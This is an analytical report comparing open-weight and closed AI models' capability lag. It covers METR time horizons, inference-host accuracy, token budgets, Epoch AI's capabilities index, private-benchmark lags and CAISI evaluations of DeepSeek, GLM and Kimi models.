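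Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it gains when customers distrust other hosts. But the vLLM engineer reproduced the problem independently and published the causes. Moonshot's later post *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6, reports frequent complaints about odd benchmark scores since the release of K2 Thinking. Moonshot traced a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings, and found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Its newer checks include a full coding test with an agent. They also include long mathematics problems, because short tests hide some faults in memory handling and quantization.

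METR's last open-weight result was at high risk of such faults. METR ran K2 Thinking through Novita AI and published its time horizon 13 days after the model's release, when hosts had had little time to find them. Novita's setup may still have been sound.

### One model on many hosts

Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, changing only the host, and every model's score varied. In the widest spread The Decoder highlighted, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the best of 15 hosts and below 40% on the worst. Some hosts cut replies short, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Epoch AI also found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

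The spread overstates the risk of error in published scores, because Epoch AI deliberately counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers. When it publishes scores, it normally reruns failed requests until no errors remain.

Early faults can also disappear quickly. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b on a 2025 mathematics competition across 11 hosts. Willison (2025) reported the results in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, ten days after the model's release. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, had 36.7%. Microsoft Azure had 80%, because an old version of vLLM ignored the request for high reasoning effort and used medium. Five days later, Azure's score had risen to 93.3%.

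METR logged its result for gpt-oss-120b on 6 August 2025, one day after the model's release. An evaluation normally takes at least a week or two, so METR probably had access before the release. If so, the public hosts' early faults wouldn't have affected the result.

Artificial Analysis (2026) now measures hosts regularly. It runs the official weights on its own hardware as a reference and gives each host the same three tests, on tool calls, hard academic questions and long documents. As Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* explains, a host's accuracy is the average of three ratios:

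accuracy = ⅓ × ( tools ÷ reference tools + questions ÷ reference questions + documents ÷ reference documents )

The table summarises three of the company's pages from autumn 2026: *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and, in Chinese, *GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*.

| Model | Hosts with a result | Lowest accuracy | Median | Highest |
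|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 78% | 98% | 104% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 95% | 99% | 101% |

Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro also matched the reference. But some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-call test, compared with 37% for the reference. The strictest output limits cut GLM-5.2's score on the academic questions by half or more. Numerical precision alone doesn't reliably predict a host's score. DeepInfra scores 73% and Nebius 100%, though both serve GLM-5.2 in a 4-bit format.

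Suppose a model solves half its tasks on the reference setup, and a host lowers that success rate in the same proportion as in the table. On a METR curve of typical slope, with horizons doubling every 4.3 months, a host at 98% of the reference score would add about nine days to the measured lag, and a host at 75% would add nearly four months. The effect could be larger in agent runs, because faults accumulate, but testing a recent leading model on an ordinary host is unlikely to change the estimated lag by months.

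The developer's own service would often be the safest choice technically, but a requirement like METR's that the host keep no data can rule it out. Epoch AI notes that developers' services often give weaker guarantees about data than other hosts, so testers with private benchmarks may avoid them. Those testers then have to try several hosts to find one that reproduces a known score.

### Whether the token budget was large enough

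In its June 2025 test, METR gave DeepSeek-R1 and R1-0528 up to eight million tokens per run and the other four models two million. METR judged that only Qwen2.5-72B would have gained substantially from more tokens, but had trouble running it on a larger budget because the host was unreliable.

METR bases such judgments on a plot of score against tokens. For each number of tokens *x*, it counts every run that hadn't finished by then as a failure:

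S(x) = (sum of the scores of runs that finished within *x* tokens) ÷ (number of runs)

If the curve flattens well before the cap, most of the runs still going at the end were not about to succeed, and a larger budget would add little. If the curve is still climbing at the cap, the budget may have been too small. The same is true if it jumps suddenly just before the cap, which can mean that agents rushed to submit unfinished work as their tokens ran out. The plot can't prove that a budget was sufficient, because an agent that knows its limit may plan differently under a larger one.

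A rising curve doesn't prove the opposite either, as METR found when it reran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with a budget of 32 million tokens instead of 8 million.

A check by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) bears more directly on lag. AISI matched open-weight models with closed ones on short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. According to a footnote in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the matches stayed the same with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks. The extra tokens may still have raised the scores.

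The budget therefore probably matters little for METR's DeepSeek lags. It could matter more for Qwen2.5-72B, whose look-back lag depends on a near-tie with GPT-4. But even a 20% longer horizon would only reduce Qwen's interpolated lag from 18.4 months to about 16, which is still much longer than DeepSeek's.

### Elicitation time and sampling settings

METR spent one working day on elicitation for each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and warned that other scaffolds might get much better performance from them. AISI did no elicitation specific to open-weight models and says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" their maximum capability. Neither organisation quantifies how much capability its tests missed, which would require repeating a test after a further week or two of elicitation work.

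Sampling settings are a small part of elicitation but are easy to get wrong. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Top-p excludes the least likely tokens. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever customers use Kimi's reasoning mode on its service.

METR used a temperature of 0.7 for the Qwen models, 0.6 for the two R1 models and zero for the two V3 models. The zero setting may have contributed to DeepSeek-V3's tendency to repeat actions that had just failed, since a model that always picks the most likely token has less chance of breaking out of a loop. This is a guess, and the only measured effect of changing such settings is small. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread no wider than between identical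 runs.

### Training after release

Training an open-weight model further can produce much larger gains. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this, whereas only the developer of a closed model can retrain it freely.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks written by experts at their company, Surge AI. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher reward. The reward for each attempt was the share of hidden checks it passed, or zero if it broke anything that had worked before. Training took a single pass through the tasks on 64 GPUs and changed only a small add-on to the model, not its original weights.

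| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

By the same rough conversion as for hosts, the first three gains are worth about one and a half, four and six months. The other three gains start from scores too close to zero to convert, and SWE-Marathon's 20-point gain is only four tasks. But these three benchmarks include the longest tasks, and the model went from failing nearly all of them to solving a few. The original model had often come close, and its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the checks for the new feature.

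Some of the difference in any such table is noise. On DeepSWE, the untrained model solved 30 tasks when Mehta and colleagues ran it, while the public leaderboard lists 35 with the same scaffold. They used the public figure as their baseline, which makes their reported gain smaller.

Smaller models can gain more from additional training. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for completing intermediate stages of a task as well as for the final result. Qwen3.5-9B gained 20.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 13.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The larger and newer Qwen3.8-27B gained only 1.2 and 7.7, presumably because its developer had already done more of this training. Extra computation during the test also helps. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), guiding the agent as it worked raised a retrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 63.5% to 71.2%.

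Some reported gains shrink when the model is retested. OpenSWE-32B, a retrained Qwen model, scored 62.4% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, according to its developers. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that the published weights scored 44.0% in a rerun on 100 of those tasks. If the 100 were chosen at random, chance would explain a difference of about ten points at most. OpenSWE's developers hadn't published their scaffold, so a difference in scaffolds may account for much of the rest.

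A horizon or benchmark score describes the model its developer released. A retrained version is in effect a new model with a later release date, so subtracting the gains from retraining from the measured lags would be wrong. If retraining adds four months' worth of ability but the retrained version comes out three months after the original, the lag shrinks by only one month. The gains matter more for judging risk, because someone who wants to misuse a model can also retrain it, making it more capable than a test of the released weights would show.

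### Errors in the other direction

Testers can also underestimate closed models, which makes the lag look too short. Many use one generic interface for every model, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's models score up to 3% higher on SWE-bench Verified through OpenAI's newer interface. If that means percentage points, the difference corresponds to about a month of lag. But a generic interface can lower the scores of open-weight models even more. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reported a difference of 23 points between its own interface and the generic one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

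Running a closed model below its highest reasoning setting would be a more serious mistake. When Azure accidentally ran gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, the model's mathematics score fell by 13 points, which gives some idea of the size of the effect. The effect on long agent tasks could be larger or smaller. A lag based on developers' own scores has another bias, because outsiders can't always reproduce the scores of open-weight models, as the OpenSWE case suggests.

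On balance, the known errors probably make METR's and AISI's estimates of the lag somewhat too long. The effect of host quality has been measured best, though mostly on short tests, and the few checks on token budgets found little effect. The largest unknown is how much limited elicitation lowers open models' scores.

Most of K2 Thinking's lag would remain even if Novita's setup had substantially reduced its measured horizon. If the setup had reduced the horizon by a quarter, the true horizon would be 77 minutes instead of 58, and the interpolated lag would be 7.3 months instead of 8.3. The setup would have had to halve the horizon to bring the lag below four months.

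## Epoch AI's estimates from its capabilities index

Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so one bad host or badly matched scaffold has less effect. On this index, open-weight models trailed closed ones by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in the first five months of 2026. Both figures use a lenient rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Under a stricter rule, the 2026 lag is six or seven months, close to the late-2025 lag on METR's horizons.

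### How the index is fitted

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the capabilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

expected score = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

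The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power.

The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which works because different models have taken some of the same tests. Suppose one model has taken tests 1 and 2, another has taken tests 3 and 4, and a third has taken all four. The third model's scores show how hard tests 3 and 4 are compared with tests 1 and 2, so the first two models can be compared even though they share no test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

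A benchmark's slope determines how precisely a single score can estimate a model's ECI. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Near the 50% mark, a five-point error in the WeirdML score shifts the implied ECI by 2.5 points, while the same error on ARC-AGI shifts it by about one. The best closed models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so the error equals about two months of progress on WeirdML and less than one month on ARC-AGI.

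Epoch AI made its lag estimates with an earlier version of the fit, which minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. It has since moved to a Bayesian version, which directly gives a range of plausible values for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a model needs at least four scores, and the index takes its best score on each benchmark across reasoning settings and hosts. A faulty host therefore doesn't lower an open-weight model's score, provided someone has also tested the model on a good one.

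### What the index can say about long software tasks

In September 2026 the index had 59 benchmarks. Roughly 16 require an agent to use tools over many steps, and about half of those involve software, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and METR's time horizons. About 30 consist of questions, mathematics problems or short puzzles. The rest are mixed, and some are hard to classify. The index was smaller at the time of the May estimate, and Epoch AI's *Overview* gave 41 benchmarks in June.

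These counts understate the weight of agentic tests for recent models. In the current fit, the information a score carries about a model's capability is roughly proportional to

α² × p × (1 − p)

where *p* is the expected score, if the benchmarks are equally noisy. At 50% the last two factors multiply to 0.25, and at 99% to 0.01. A benchmark that a model has nearly solved therefore counts for about a twenty-fifth as much as an equally steep one on which it scores half. Many of the question sets are old tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, which hardly affect the ranking of 2026 models.

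Correlations between benchmarks also support using one general score. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation in model rankings of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, against 0.79 within a category. Models that do well at answering questions usually do well as agents. But the correlation would stay high even if every open-weight model lost a few months' worth of ability on long tasks, because the strongest models would still outrank the weakest.

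Comparing lags for open-weight models that have both an ECI score and a METR time horizon is a better check. The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. Each lag is interpolated between the record-setting closed models just above and below the open model, with o1 dated 5 December 2024 for both measures.

| Open-weight model | ECI | Lag by ECI, months | Lag by METR's 50% horizon, months |
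|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 129.1 | 4.0 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 137.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 142.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 140.7 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

Qwen2.5-72B was four months behind closed models on ECI but a year and a half behind on METR's tasks, so a general index can badly understate the lag on long agentic tasks. For each of the six later models, the two lags differ by at most two months, and they average 6.0 months on ECI and 6.3 on METR's tasks. This agreement gives some reason to trust time horizons predicted from ECI.

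Some of the agreement is expected, because the index uses METR's horizons as one of its inputs. The comparison also covers just six models, none newer than November 2025.

Epoch AI also calculates an ECI for software engineering, using only the relevant benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a higher software score than general score does relatively well on software. The software scores can't show whether software is progressing faster than capabilities overall, because Epoch AI rescales them to rise at the same pace as the general index.

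### The October 2025 estimate and the older lag of a year

In 2024, before the index existed, a report from the same group estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year. ECI scores for that period indicate a similar lag. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, had an ECI of about 125, still slightly below the 126 of GPT-4, which was released 14 months earlier.

That lag was long even though the score gap was small, because the best closed models gained less than four ECI points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A model a few points behind was therefore a year behind. DeepSeek-V2 trailed the best closed model by three points at release. Two and a half months later, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came within about a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then a month old.

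For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI plotted two lines of ECI against time, one for the best closed model to date and one for the best open-weight model. It measured the gap in months between the lines at each ECI level that both had reached, then averaged the results. The average was 3.5 months, rounded to three in the headline, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The average vertical gap between the lines was 7 ECI points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

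Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one even if it scored lower, as long as the difference wasn't statistically significant. By that standard, DeepSeek-V2 had caught up with GPT-4. The average lag also covers nearly three years, including the months in 2024 when Llama 3.1 405B was level with the closed frontier, so it is weak evidence of the lag in October 2025.

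Epoch AI warned that its estimate of the latest gap was probably too large, because it had no scores yet for newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b, which it expected to beat DeepSeek-R1-0528. The scores it later published put gpt-oss-120b slightly below R1-0528. The warning was still right, because Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking of July 2025, which was also missing from the October scores, scored about three points higher than R1-0528.

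### The May 2026 estimate, day by day

The newer estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each of those 148 days, Epoch AI did the following:

1. It found the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those released by that day.
2. It looked back along the record of best closed models for the most recent date on which the leader was *not* significantly better than this open-weight model.
3. It counted the days since that date.

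The average came to four months. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

Epoch AI tests for significance using bootstrap samples, as METR does for its confidence intervals. Each time, it resamples the whole set of benchmark scores, refits the index and checks whether the open-weight model scores higher than the older closed model. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits.

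The 5% rule favors the open-weight model, which can have a lower score than the closed model, lose in 94% of the refits and still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

The published scores make it possible to retrace the stricter version. Four open-weight models led in turn:

| Best open-weight model | Days in the lead | ECI | First closed model at least as high | Average gap, months |
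|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | 146.5 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 6.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 149.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.7 |

Open-weight models trail closed models by an average of seven months when weighted by days, one month more than Epoch AI's figure. A near-tie between GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94, and GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150, explains up to nine days of the difference, and the rest is unexplained.

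Averaging over days also measures something slightly different from the look-back lag. Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind when it came out, but the gap grew during the ten weeks it remained the best open-weight model, so it averaged 6.8 months over that period. The daily average shows how far behind the best open-weight model is on a typical day, which is more useful to a buyer or regulator than the gap on release days.

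The score gap also suggests the longer lag. The closed frontier gains 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap corresponds to 6.9 months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to 6.0 to 9.4 months. Epoch AI likens the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. By that ratio, an 8-point gap would mean that the best closed model had about three times the horizon of the best open-weight one.

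Epoch AI describes the gap as slightly larger than in October. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, because the method changed between the two estimates and four months is well within the interval for the October estimate.

### How uncertainty shortens the lag

Suppose a closed model's ECI is *d* points above an open-weight model's, and that this difference has a standard error of *s* points. If the refits follow a normal distribution, the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of them when

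d ≤ 1.645 × s

The rule therefore counts an open model as matching a closed one even if it scores up to 1.645 standard errors lower. Because the closed frontier is rising 14 points a year, each point of standard error shortens the estimated lag by about 1.4 months. A standard error of about 1.4 points would produce the two-month difference between Epoch AI's two estimates.

A model with few or inconsistent scores has a larger standard error, so it appears to have caught up with newer closed models. Testing it on more benchmarks would tend to lengthen its measured lag even if its ECI stayed the same. This matters most for new open-weight models, which may have little more than the minimum of four scores.

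Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and had an ECI of 151.6 in the May data. The last closed record it beats is GPT-5 Pro's 150.2, from 7 October 2025. GPT-5.1 followed on 13 November but scored 149.7, so it was never the best closed model. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, was the first closed model to score above K2.6, with 153.5. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro followed on 11 December with 153.7 and 154.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 with 155.9.

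K2.6 was 153 days (5.0 months) behind at its release, based on point estimates. The next table shows how the 5% rule would change that lag for different standard errors.

| Standard error of the difference, points | Deficit forgiven, points | Newest closed record counted as caught | Date the frontier moved beyond it | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | GPT-5 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
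| 1 | 1.6 | GPT-5 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.9 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 19 February 2026 | 2.0 |

Raising the standard error from one point to two cuts K2.6's lag by more than half, even though no model's ability changes. Epoch AI's May data give K2.6 a range from 148.4 to 159.3. The closed models' ranges are almost as wide and skewed in the same direction, so much of that uncertainty is common to all the models and cancels when two are compared within one refit. K2.6's range is therefore weaker support for the bottom row than its width suggests.

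By September, Epoch AI estimated K2.6's score at 151.0 and had narrowed the range to 149.4–152.6. If the errors in the newer scores are independent, K2.6 still counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro but not with GPT-5.2 Pro, so its lag is 4.3 months under the lenient rule.

The 5% rule is a reasonable test of whether open-weight models are demonstrably behind a given closed model, but it gives a poor central estimate of the lag because it resolves every doubt in favor of the open-weight models. Requiring the open-weight model to win in 95% of refits would be just as defensible, and would put the lag at around eight months if the errors are symmetric. The midpoint, six months, is the natural central estimate, and four months is better read as the low end of a range.

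The stricter rule is still sensitive to near-ties. In the September scores, GLM-5.1 rises by less than a point, to 150.9, but that puts it above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro and cuts its look-back lag from 8.0 months to 4.6.

The September scores also cover two later open-weight records. GLM-5.2, at 152.0, trailed closed models by 6.9 months at its release on 16 June 2026, and Kimi K3, at 157.3, trailed by 4.4 months on 16 July. With interpolation, the lags are 7.4 and 4.9 months. K3's score is closer to scaling01's first prediction of 158.3 than to the preliminary 155.5 that replaced it, so the guess of a six-and-a-half-hour horizon for K3 was probably a little low.

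### Closed models missing from the index

Epoch AI says its estimate may be too short for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones. The index also leaves out closed models without enough public scores, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons.

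Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 with restricted access, has a score on Epoch AI's cyber index but none on its general capabilities index (ECI). Anthropic has, however, published results from its own index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that this index uses Epoch AI's method with extra internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable to public ECI scores. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis of those results, concludes that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

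That allows a rough guess at Mythos Preview's public score. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an ECI of 155.0 in the September data. Six months of progress at the usual rate would add 7 points, putting Mythos Preview at about 162, and eight months would put it at about 164.

If Mythos Preview scores 162, the score gap on the day of K2.6's release grows from 7.6 points to 11, or from 6.5 months of progress to 9.4. The look-back lag doesn't change, because closed models had passed K2.6's level in November 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

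Counting the restricted model, Mythos Preview, changes the look-back lag only for open-weight models that score close to its level. Among the public models in the September data, Claude Fable 5 was the first to reach 162, on 9 June 2026. Counting Mythos Preview would move that date back to April and add two months to the lag of any open-weight model that later scores 162. It would add only about two weeks for a model that scores 161, because GPT-5.5 Pro had reached that level by 23 April.

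Whether to count restricted models depends on how the lag estimate will be used. A company choosing between models can't buy one that Anthropic offers only to selected partners, so it should compare open models with the best closed models available to the public. A government that wants to know how long it has between a dangerous ability first appearing and becoming freely available should count from the restricted model, or from the date the developer first had it working internally, if known.

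## Larger lags on private benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines public benchmarks with private ones, whose makers withhold the questions so that developers can't train or tune on them. A study that separates the two found that open-weight models lagged by eight to ten months on private benchmarks in spring 2026, about twice the lag on public ones. Secrecy may not fully explain the difference, because private benchmarks also cover different subjects and their leaderboards can omit open-weight models that would have shortened the lag.

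### The 17-benchmark comparison

*How far behind are open models?* (2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, compares open-weight and closed models on eight private and nine public benchmarks. Its authors also run WeirdML, one of the private benchmarks. The study sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. This produced about 110 data points.

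For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, so the lag for each of those is 4.3 months. If the same two models are the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counts only once.

On public benchmarks, the lag in spring 2026 was four to six months. On both public and private benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two groups have no benchmark in common, so a single faulty test can't have produced both trends. Counting only Chinese open-weight models makes little difference to the lag since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese models were notably further behind.

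These figures aren't directly comparable with look-back lags, which count only the newest match, because the threshold rule counts every gap a model closes. An open-weight model that jumps from 15% to 40% crosses several thresholds at once, and closed models may have crossed the lower ones long before the highest. This is why one data point for Kimi K2.5 is about ten months. When a reader questioned it, the reply was that K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind, but the gap it closed had been open that long.

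### Dating a gap and lucky first crossings

The 4.3-month gap between o1-preview and R1 can be plotted at September 2024, when the closed model was released, or at January 2025, when the open-weight model was released. Using the closed release date shows how long open-weight models take to match the best closed model available on a given date, while using the open release date shows how old the closed model matched by the best open-weight model is on that date.

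The WeirdML team chose to date each gap by the open release. Under forward dating, the figures for recent months would include only gaps that had already closed, which are the short ones, so open-weight models would always seem to be catching up. Backward dating avoids this bias, but it omits from the average any threshold that no open-weight model has crossed, however long the wait. If open-weight models stopped improving, no new data points would appear and the estimated lag would stay the same.

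The team's earlier post on WeirdML alone, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), contains such a case. Llama's 405-billion-parameter model took more than a year to match GPT-4. That count starts in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, because the first version of GPT-4 could not read enough text to take the test. In September 2024, o1-preview opened a new gap that was still open 11 months later, despite the release of two versions of R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. On METR's tasks, by contrast, R1 passed o1-preview after four months and gpt-oss-120b passed the full o1 after eight. WeirdML is a single benchmark of 19 tasks, and the team called its conclusions tentative.

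The 2026 study also warns of a winner's curse. Every score depends partly on luck, and the first model to pass a threshold is more likely than others to have been lucky. This affects both open and closed models, but most leaderboards test more closed models, which gives them more chances of a lucky score.

Suppose five closed models and two open-weight models all have the same true ability, and each score has a standard error of five points. On average, the best closed score will be 5.8 points too high and the better open-weight score 2.8. The three-point difference corresponds to a little under a month of lag by the rough conversion used for scaffolds. This bias is too small to explain a four-month difference between private and public tests, and it would affect both kinds of test similarly unless private leaderboards test relatively fewer open-weight models.

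### The agentic benchmarks among the 17

Only two of the 17 benchmarks are fully agentic: METR's time horizons, which the study classes as private, and Terminal-Bench, which is public. WeirdML is borderline because a model gets five tries at its code in each run and the best result counts. Aider Polyglot tests code editing. The other 13 consist of questions, maths problems, puzzles and a test of reading long texts.

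Applying the threshold rule to METR's horizons in ten-minute steps gives these lags. The first three rows use METR's June 2025 figures, and the last two use its later figures.

| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 |
| 20 minutes | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| 30 minutes | o1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5.7 |
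| 40 minutes | o1 | gpt-oss-120b | 8.0 |
| 50 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.4 |

Thresholds remove some of the near-ties that affect the look-back rule. DeepSeek-V3 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet both pass ten minutes, so the 15-second gap between them no longer matters. But thresholds create new near-ties when a model's horizon is close to the cutoff. METR first put o1's horizon at 39 minutes and later at 41. With the first figure, o1 misses the 40-minute threshold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet becomes the first closed model to pass it, and the lag at that threshold falls from 8.0 months to 5.3.

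The lags in the last two rows are at the lower end of the study's range for private benchmarks. But both rows date from 2025, so the estimate of eight to ten months for spring 2026 depends mainly on puzzles, maths and other tests that involve little or no agentic work.

Terminal-Bench is a poor public counterpart to METR's tasks because its leaderboard accepts submissions that use different scaffolds. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, provides a better one. It combines four newer agentic benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the team ran most of the tests itself. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. The public lag on agentic work is thus about five or six months, compared with about eight on METR's mostly private tasks, but the two estimates are based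 on different models and dates.

### CAISI's evaluations

The US government's CAISI runs public and unpublished tests on the same models under the same conditions. When it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it didn't describe any of the tests as unpublished or report a lag in months. On SWE-bench Verified, K2 Thinking solved 56.2% of the tasks, compared with 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so K2 Thinking was at least five and a half months behind on that test.

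When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains and put it about eight months behind. Two of the nine were unpublished. One was PortBench, which CAISI built. In it, an agent has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests score the result. The other was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

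| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | Unpublished | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
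| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Three maths tests | Public | 96–97% | 90–93% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

To estimate a lag from these scores, CAISI fits a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task. Its method is much like Epoch AI's, but it fits single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and uses the same slope for every task. It gives equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. On CAISI's scale, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

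V4 Pro scores close to GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. CAISI also fits straight trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models, and the lines are roughly eight months apart. The statistical interval on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way. Closed models gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so 28 points is less than a month of progress.

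The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which had come out 187 days earlier, a lag of 6.1 months. This isn't good evidence that open-weight models were catching up, because the tests had changed. The GLM-5.2 results omit ARC-AGI-2, leaving PortBench as the only unpublished capability test. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, slightly below V4 Pro's 43.8%. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored far below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

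The later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking tasks and does not give a lag in months.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

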